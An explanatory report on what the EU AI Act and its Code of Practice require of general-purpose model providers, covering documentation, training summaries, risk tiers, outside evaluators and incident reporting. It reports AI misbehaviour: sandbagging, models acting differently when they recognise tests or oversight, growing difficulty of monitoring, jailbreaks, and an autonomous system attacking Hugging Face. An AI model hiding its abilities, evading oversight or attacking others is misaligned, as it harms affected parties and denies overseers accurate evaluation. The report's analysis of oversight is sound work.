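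The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The same recital says that being transparent and open-source is not enough to excuse such a model from the rules. An authority cannot learn from the published parameters which tests the developer ran before release, or what it found. Those tests matter at least as much as they do for a closed model, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

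If both example models from the last section had open licences, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model would need only the copyright policy and the training summary. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have all four duties, as well as those for the most capable models.

### Annex XI and the Model Documentation Form

*Annex XI* sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Section 1 applies to every provider that is not exempt, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". It first requires a general description of the model, covering its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, means of distribution, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence.

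The provider must then describe the model's development in more detail, including the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model optimises for. It must record the type, origin and amount of data, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It must also state the amount of computation, the training time and the energy consumption.

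The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns this list into a form. Companies that sign the chapter may fill in the form or record the same information in another way. They must update this information when the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

Suppose a company sells the 70-billion-parameter model through an API under the name Linden. It trained Linden on 15 trillion tokens, using 4,000 chips for 46 days. The table shows some of the company's entries in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. In the table, "customers" means companies that build the model into their own systems.

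| Field | Entry for the AI Office | Version for others |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer that predicts the next token | Authorities and customers: the same |
| Number of parameters | 7.0 × 10^10 | Authorities and customers: 50 to 100 billion |
| Origin of data | Web crawling, public datasets, synthetic data | Authorities and customers: the same |
| Amount of training data | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | National authorities: 2 × 10^13 tokens |
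| Measures against bias | Measured how often the text links each sex with 200 occupations, and rebalanced it | National authorities: the same |
| Training time | 46 days, or 1.8 × 10^5 chip-days | National authorities: 1 to 3 months |
| Training computation | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | National authorities: 10^24 FLOP |
| Energy used in training | 6.2 × 10^3 MWh | National authorities: the same |
| Computation to generate 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP | National authorities: the same |

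An official can check several of these entries against each other. The usual formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 4,000 chips running for 46 days perform almost the same total. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they use about 6,200 megawatt-hours. If the company had reported 600 megawatt-hours, the AI Office would have good reason to ask how it measured its energy use.

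The form recommends describing the architecture in 20 words, the training process in 400 and the reasons for the main design choices in 200. Descriptions of this length are enough for an authority to understand roughly how the company built the model, but not to reproduce it.

#### What customers receive

*Annex XII* lists the minimum information that providers must give companies that build on the model, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and how it works with other hardware and software. Providers that sign the transparency chapter give customers this information without waiting for a request.

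The customers' version of the form omits some useful entries. Suppose a software firm uses Linden as the basis for the tool that ranks job applicants. The firm must check its own data for bias, but its version omits Linden's entry on measures against bias, so it would have to ask the provider for that information. Under the Code, the provider must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, if the firm needs the information to understand the model's limitations or comply with the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

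#### No field for test results

The form has no field for test results. Article 53 requires every non-exempt provider to document "the results of its evaluation", but Annex XI mentions evaluation results only in Section 2, which is for the most capable models. The form follows Section 1 of the annex, so Linden's provider could complete every field without recording how well the model performs.

A careful provider would attach its test results to the form, because Article 53 expressly mentions evaluation results and describes the contents of Annex XI as a minimum. The transparency chapter also says that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The provider might argue that the legislators did not intend to require this, since they reserved the detailed evaluation requirements for the most capable models, but the wording of Article 53 is against that argument.

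### What counts as documenting performance

Section 2 of Annex XI adds three items for models with systemic risk. The first is a detailed description of how the provider evaluated the model, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations. The second, where applicable, covers adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and adaptations such as fine-tuning. The third, where applicable, describes how the system's software components fit together. The Code covers these items in its Safety and Security chapter, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities.

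A benchmark score alone would not satisfy the first item. If the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model reported only that the model answered 80% of 1,000 science questions correctly, readers could interpret that figure in several ways.

Some of the questions may have been in the model's training data. Benchmarks are often public, and a developer that collects text from the web can easily collect the answers too. If 300 of the 1,000 questions were in the training data and the model answered 95% of those correctly, it may have memorized those 285 answers. It answered 515 of the other 700 correctly, or about 74%, which is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions. Some of those 700 may still resemble text in the training data.

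The number of attempts matters as well. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 92%

Two developers could truthfully report scores of 40% and 92% for the same model. The lower score applies to customers who ask once and use the answer. The higher one is relevant to customers who can generate several answers, check them automatically and discard the wrong ones, as programmers often can.

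Prompts and tools can also affect test scores. A model may score higher if the prompt contains worked examples or tells it to reason at length. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, and a web search might find the test's published answers. When a model uses such tools, the test measures the whole system, which is one reason to document how the system's components fit together.

Test scores also have sampling error. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a rival's score of 82% would not clearly be better. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 8 points.

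For someone else to interpret or repeat the result, the provider would need to record:

- the exact versions of the model and the benchmark;
- the prompts, tools and limits on reasoning time;
- the number of attempts and how it chose the answer that counted;
- how it graded the answers, including the name and instructions of any AI model that did the grading;
- how it looked for test questions in the training data, and the score without them;
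- the margin of error.

If the provider also supplies the code that ran the test, another laboratory can repeat it without guessing at these details. Annex XI does not list these details individually, so a provider could give less and argue that its description is detailed enough. But an evaluation that nobody can interpret hardly meets the requirement to describe criteria, metrics and methods.

The provider also has to choose tests that could reveal the model's limitations, and record what it found. A model that scores 80% in English might score 55% in Latvian, and a company that wants to sell a product in Latvia will learn more from the Latvian score than from the overall one. A model might also do well on textbook questions but badly on questions with missing information.

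### The copyright policy

EU copyright law allows developers to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse text and data, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Websites often reserve it with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. Article 53 requires a provider's policy to cover how it will identify and respect these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate.

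The Code's copyright chapter makes this more specific. Providers that sign it agree not to bypass paywalls when crawling the web, to exclude websites known for persistent piracy, and to follow robots.txt. They also agree to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. They do not have to publish the policy, though the Code encourages them to publish a summary.

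According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the model is on the EU market. A developer that trained its model in Texas would have to respect a French newspaper's reservation of rights. The Act sets out that reach in a recital, and copyright law normally applies only within a country's territory, so a developer could contest it in court.

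Companies can sign the whole Code or only parts of it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list.

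### The public summary of training content

Providers must use the Commission's template for the training summary, including providers that have not signed the Code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for different amounts of detail for different kinds of data:

| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
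| Large public datasets | Name and link, or a description if there is no link |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
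| Users' data | Whether it used any, what kind, and from which of its products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced them |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text. Smaller companies may list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The provider must also describe how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

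The template asks for the total amount of data only in broad bands. Linden's provider would tick "more than 10 trillion tokens" for its 15 trillion. The next band down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

The summary must be available when the model goes on the market. If the provider later trains the model on more data that affects the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The European Commission lets one summary cover several models only if their summaries would be identical. Otherwise, a later version needs its own summary, which can cover only the additional data and link to the original.

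The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the template and says the federation had repeatedly called for more detail. The criticism is understandable from a small website's position. If Linden's provider crawled two million domains, it would list the 200,000 that supplied the most content. That list would probably include a national newspaper but not a photographer's personal site. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used domains outside the list. Even the newspaper would not learn which of its articles the provider used.

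The Commission replies that the Act requires a summary, which recital 107 describes as "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. The Commission also wants to protect trade secrets. The wording of the Act favours its position, but under the same recital the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, and the template does little to help most small rightsholders do so.

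### How much developers disclose

In June 2023, before the Act became law, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University made the first attempt to grade developers against it. They scored ten providers on twelve requirements from the European Parliament's draft, with up to four points per requirement. The open model BLOOM came first with 36 out of 48 points, and three providers got less than a quarter. Parliament's draft differed from the final Act, so these scores are useful only as history. Bommasani later became vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's transparency chapter.

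#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Bommasani also helped create an annual index of what AI developers disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computation, 30 cover the model and its evaluation, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers gathered information on the other six, using AI agents to help with the search and checking the results.

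The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

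Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations but often say too little about their methods for others to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Readers therefore could not correct any of their models' scores for this overlap, as in the earlier example, where 80% became 74%.

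A low score does not mean that a company has broken the law, because the index measures what companies tell the public and the Act lets them keep most of their documentation private. The index also counts disclosures that the Act does not require, such as water use and an organisation chart. Companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they said more about topics such as usage policies, but this comparison cannot show whether signing made them more open.

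#### The training summaries

The training summaries are better evidence of compliance, since the law requires providers to publish them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 checks for grading them. Some checks measure transparency, such as whether an answer is clear and complete, and others measure usefulness, meaning whether people can find, understand and act on the summary.

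In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The lowest scores, 33% and 25%, went to a document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which did not say that it was meant as the summary the Act requires. Its answer to the template's question about crawled data was that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

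When grading the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, so a provider that does everything the law requires can still lose marks. One of them scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is less reliable than two people scoring separately. A summary can also score well because the template requires so little. The image company Bria AI received 87% and 95%. It said it trained its model only on licensed data, and providers need to reveal almost nothing about such data.

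The leading developers published their first summaries shortly before the AI Office could begin enforcement. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models in December, and Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported the following March that the leading developers had still published none. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and almost a year after the duty took effect. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines influenced developers more than the duty alone did.

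*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the 242 checks, describes what the new summaries leave out. As of 7 August, no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of domains. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions. Some used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether the company actually did so. The template's requirements are modest, but the summaries would have given more information if providers had met them.

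By late 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
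| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Small developers of open models take most of the top places, so it is hard to argue that the template is too burdensome to complete. Large companies may have more to lose from a full answer, because some face lawsuits over their training data and their competitors would also read the list.

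The group also could not find summaries for 46 models that it believes need them. That figure is preliminary, and some of these models may share another model's summary. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says it applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Under the Commission's rules, one summary can cover several releases only while its content stays the same. If OpenAI trains a later release on new kinds of data, it must update the summary or publish another one.

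## What must developers of the most capable models show about safety?

Providers of the most capable models have four duties on top of the documentation duties in the previous section. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires them to:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
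- record serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify which risks to test for, how much risk is too much, or when the AI Office should see the results. Recital 114 adds that providers should evaluate a model before it first goes on the market, with internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

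The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into ten commitments. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote the chapter. It requires providers to use the state of the art for many steps, and defines that as more advanced than best practice.

Suppose the company that trains the 400-billion-parameter model signs this chapter. It calls the model Rowan, has no other model above the threshold, and plans to launch on 1 September 2027. The table shows the company's main deadlines.

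| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2027 | The company notifies the Commission before training | Estimate of the training computation |
| 3 May 2027 | Deadline for approving the Framework | The full Framework, within five business days of approval |
| 1 September 2027 | Launch | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 September 2027 | Latest date for the full Model Report if the company sent an interim one | The full Model Report |
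| 1 March 2028 | Six-month update, if Rowan is still among the company's most capable models | The updated Model Report |
| 1 September 2028 | Yearly review of the Framework | Any new version, within five business days of approval |

### The Framework

The Framework describes how a provider manages systemic risk across all its models. The provider must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. Rowan's Framework is therefore due while the model is still in training, before its capabilities are fully known.

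In the Framework, the company must define the levels of risk it will use to judge its models, which the Code calls tiers, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must specify when during development it will run quick tests and who is responsible for each part of the work. It must also state whether outsiders, including governments, can influence a decision to proceed.

For each risk with tiers, the Framework also includes the company's estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. For example, the company might estimate a 60% chance of reaching the next tier for cyberattacks within a year, and explain its assumptions. These forecasts give the AI Office some time to prepare.

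The company must review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works, for instance after a serious incident. The review assesses whether the Framework will be adequate for the coming year and whether the company has followed it. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office any new version of the Framework, but not the review. Each new version needs a log of what changed and why, so a company that relaxes its own limits has to explain the change to the AI Office.

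### Which risks the provider must consider

Every provider that signs the chapter must analyse four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
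| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks in the table. But under the Code, a provider can conclude after a proper search that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights.

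A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Suppose many teenagers come to depend on Rowan for companionship. The company must consider this, because public mental health is one of the Code's examples. But it could argue that much weaker models cause the same dependence, so the risk is not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the AI Office accepts that argument, the company would not have to assess this risk under this chapter, even if it affects millions of people.

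For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. In a scenario for Rowan, a small criminal group might use the model to find flaws in hospital software and attack dozens of hospitals at once.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The company now has to find out how much Rowan would help such a group. Suppose it gives Rowan 200 hacking tasks on practice networks, and Rowan solves 41% of them with ordinary prompts. With better tools, more time and fine-tuning for hacking, it solves 54%.

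The Code requires providers to bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and resources that the attackers in the scenario would have. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example when it recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Test results must be accurate within the test itself, which requires enough tasks and the use of questions that were not in the model's training data. They must also be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test, so the company should record how its practice networks differ from a real hospital's. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks, and it requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

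The provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year attempt the hospital attack, and each has a 2% chance of success without Rowan and 5% with it. Rowan would then cause

20 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.6

extra successful attacks a year. If safeguards remove 90% of that effect, the figure falls to 0.06. If attackers learn to get around them, so that they remove only half of it, the figure is 0.3, five times as high. The estimate depends heavily on how well the safeguards withstand attack, which is why the Code requires providers to test them with methods such as jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

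The Code lets providers express risk as a number, a rating such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". When the data are poor, words are less misleading than invented figures, but they make it harder for the AI Office to compare two companies, because one may use "unlikely" to mean a 1% chance and the other a 20% chance.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

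For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Suppose the company's Framework places a model in its second tier for cyber offence if the model can solve 60% of the hacking tasks. The Code requires a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the company uses a margin of 10 percentage points, it must treat any model that scores 50% or more as second-tier. That includes Rowan, which scored 54% and would be in the first tier without the margin.

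The margin makes sense here because a 200-task test has a sampling error of about 7 points either way, so Rowan's true rate could be as high as 61%.

The company must now apply the safeguards its Framework sets for the second tier. It might train Rowan to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for signs of an attack and restrict the strongest hacking features to vetted security firms. It must also protect the model from theft, since thieves could remove these safeguards. If the company planned to let anyone download Rowan, it could not rely on monitoring or filters, because users could run the model without them.

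After adding safeguards, the company assesses the risks again. Under the Code it may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as delaying the launch, restricting access or withdrawing a model already on sale.

### The Model Report

The Model Report explains this decision to the AI Office. In it, the company must justify why Rowan's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, such as the publication of a jailbreak that regularly defeats the model's safeguards.

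The report also contains all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explains how the company ran and scored each test. The company must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when someone draws out the model's full abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to show how a test works but will usually miss behaviour that occurs in one run out of fifty.

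Other parts of the report describe how the company intends Rowan to behave, including its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If a change in training has made the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow, that may belong in the report too.

The company must send the AI Office its Model Report by launch day, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape.

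The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so Rowan could go on sale on 1 September before anyone at the AI Office has read the report.

The company must update the report if something seriously weakens its justification. Before releasing a new ability that would do this, such as letting Rowan control a user's computer, the company must finish a new assessment and update the report. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an update every six months unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as "similarly safe".

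A model can qualify as similarly safe if it scores no higher than an earlier, safe model on relevant benchmarks and raises no materially new risks. A smaller version of Rowan might qualify, which would save the company much of the work. The earlier model must normally have been through the full process. But a model already on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as the comparison if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

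The public sees much less than the AI Office. Providers must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Independent external evaluators

The Code goes further than the Act by normally requiring outside testing. Besides running its own tests, the company must have qualified, independent evaluators test Rowan for each systemic risk before launch. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and the company cannot control their conclusions.

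The requirement for outside evaluation has two exceptions. It does not apply to a similarly safe model, or to a provider that searches early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

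The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its internal calculations and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The company must include any available outside reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

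After launch, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to Rowan, unless Rowan is a similarly safe model. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for responsible disclosure, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

#### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two developers let outside assessors work inside their companies, which the Code does not require. Both had signed a White House accord that includes pledges on outside evaluation. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors.

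The terms differ considerably. At Anthropic, the METR team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto the team's findings. At OpenAI, six people will examine whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

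| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Code, before launch | The model and the information needed to test it | Evaluators control publication, subject to confidentiality |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |
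| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce acknowledges that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

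Redactions can limit what readers learn from an outside assessment even when the assessor has good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major report from inside the company, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears on loss of control. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

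The AI Office gets more information than the public because the provider's own Model Report must contain all relevant evaluation results. But the Code allows confidentiality agreements to limit what the provider passes on from outside reports. If METR worked on Rowan under similar terms, the AI Office might receive the redacted version of METR's report. The Code also lets providers have evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received.

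Money can also affect independence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Such a partner's independence under the Code would depend on who pays for the evaluations and how much the evaluator relies on that income. Transluce avoids this problem at OpenAI by accepting no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

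### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. At Rowan, a committee of the board could oversee the whole process. The head of research, whose work creates the risk, would be responsible for managing it. A chief risk officer would support and monitor that work, and the head of internal audit would tell the board whether the process is adequate.

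The chief risk officer in this structure must not also run research or product development, because someone who has to meet a launch date has a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably. A provider that adopts this structure, in a form suited to its risks, is presumed to comply with the rule on responsibilities. A smaller company can use a simpler version, with one board member in charge of oversight.

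The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The Code's examples of a healthy attitude include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how providers should interpret these rules. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It also compares the rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A checklist can establish that a company has a chief risk officer, but not whether that person can stop a launch. The Code does not require a power of veto, although the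 Model Report must describe how the company reached its decision to proceed.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
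| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Suppose the company learns on 10 November that criminals used Rowan to break into a hospital's network. It must report the breach by 15 November, or by 12 November if the attack caused serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

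The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. An analysis of the root cause can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

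The rules are less clear for models still in development. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Code applies to incidents throughout a model's life, including development before launch. But a provider could argue that the exclusions in Article 2 free it from any legal duty to report an incident caused by a model it never releases. According to Uuk, the Commission has nonetheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about how many such incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

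### Can providers judge their own models?

The main objection to this system is that providers decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a competitor uses the same 200 hacking tasks as Rowan's developer but starts its second tier at 80% instead of 60%. A model that solves 65% would need stronger safeguards at Rowan's developer than at the competitor. The Code has no maximum level of risk, and the company that sets the limit also earns money from the launch.

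Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a similar criticism in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should develop the ability to check claims about evaluation results and computation.

A common limit would be hard to set because companies use different tests, and a score that indicates danger on one may mean little on another. Under the Code, a provider must at least explain why its limits keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives every signatory's Framework, so it can also ask a provider why its limit is, say, 20 points higher than a competitor's.

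The quality of the tests is a more serious problem, because even a sensible limit is of little use if the test misses what the model can or will do. Some dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing it. If the model handles ten million tasks a day after launch, the harmful behaviour would occur about 1,000 times daily.

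Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in promoting evaluators inside companies, but its point about timing is sound, because a test just before launch cannot prevent harm that a model causes while only the developer's staff are using it.

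The Code partly addresses this with quick tests during development. It also forbids providers to continue developing or using a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. But those tests do not have to meet the Code's quality standards, and the first full assessment is due only before launch. A provider could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before anyone tests it thoroughly.

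The hardest problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' behaviour changes when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. A good result may therefore show only how the model behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Reading the model's chain of thought can help, but the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

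Outside evaluators face the same scientific limits as the companies. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

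Defenders of the Code can reply that it allows for imperfect tests. The safety margin must account for abilities the tests failed to bring out, the past accuracy of similar assessments and safeguards that attackers defeat. The provider must also document its uncertainties and assumptions, so the AI Office can see where the argument for releasing the model is weak.

This reply works well for errors whose size a provider can estimate. Rowan's margin of 10 points is larger than its sampling error of 7. But if Rowan recognised the test and held back, its true ability might be 90% rather than 54%, and a margin of 10 points would be far too small. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no formula. If the company finds signs that Rowan recognises its tests, it would be safer to assume the model belongs in a higher tier and apply that tier's safeguards, whatever the score.

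## What must developers of the most capable models show about cybersecurity?

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The duty applies whether the provider sells the model by itself or inside a product. Providers separately assess the risk of cyber offence, such as a model helping someone attack a hospital. High-risk systems have their own cybersecurity rule in Article 15.

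Recital 115 of the AI Act lists threats that providers should consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and ways around the model's safety measures. It suggests protecting the model's weights (its parameters), algorithms, servers and data sets.

Security and cyber offence are still connected, because thieves who copied Rowan, the 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section, could remove its safeguards.

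### Why the weights matter most

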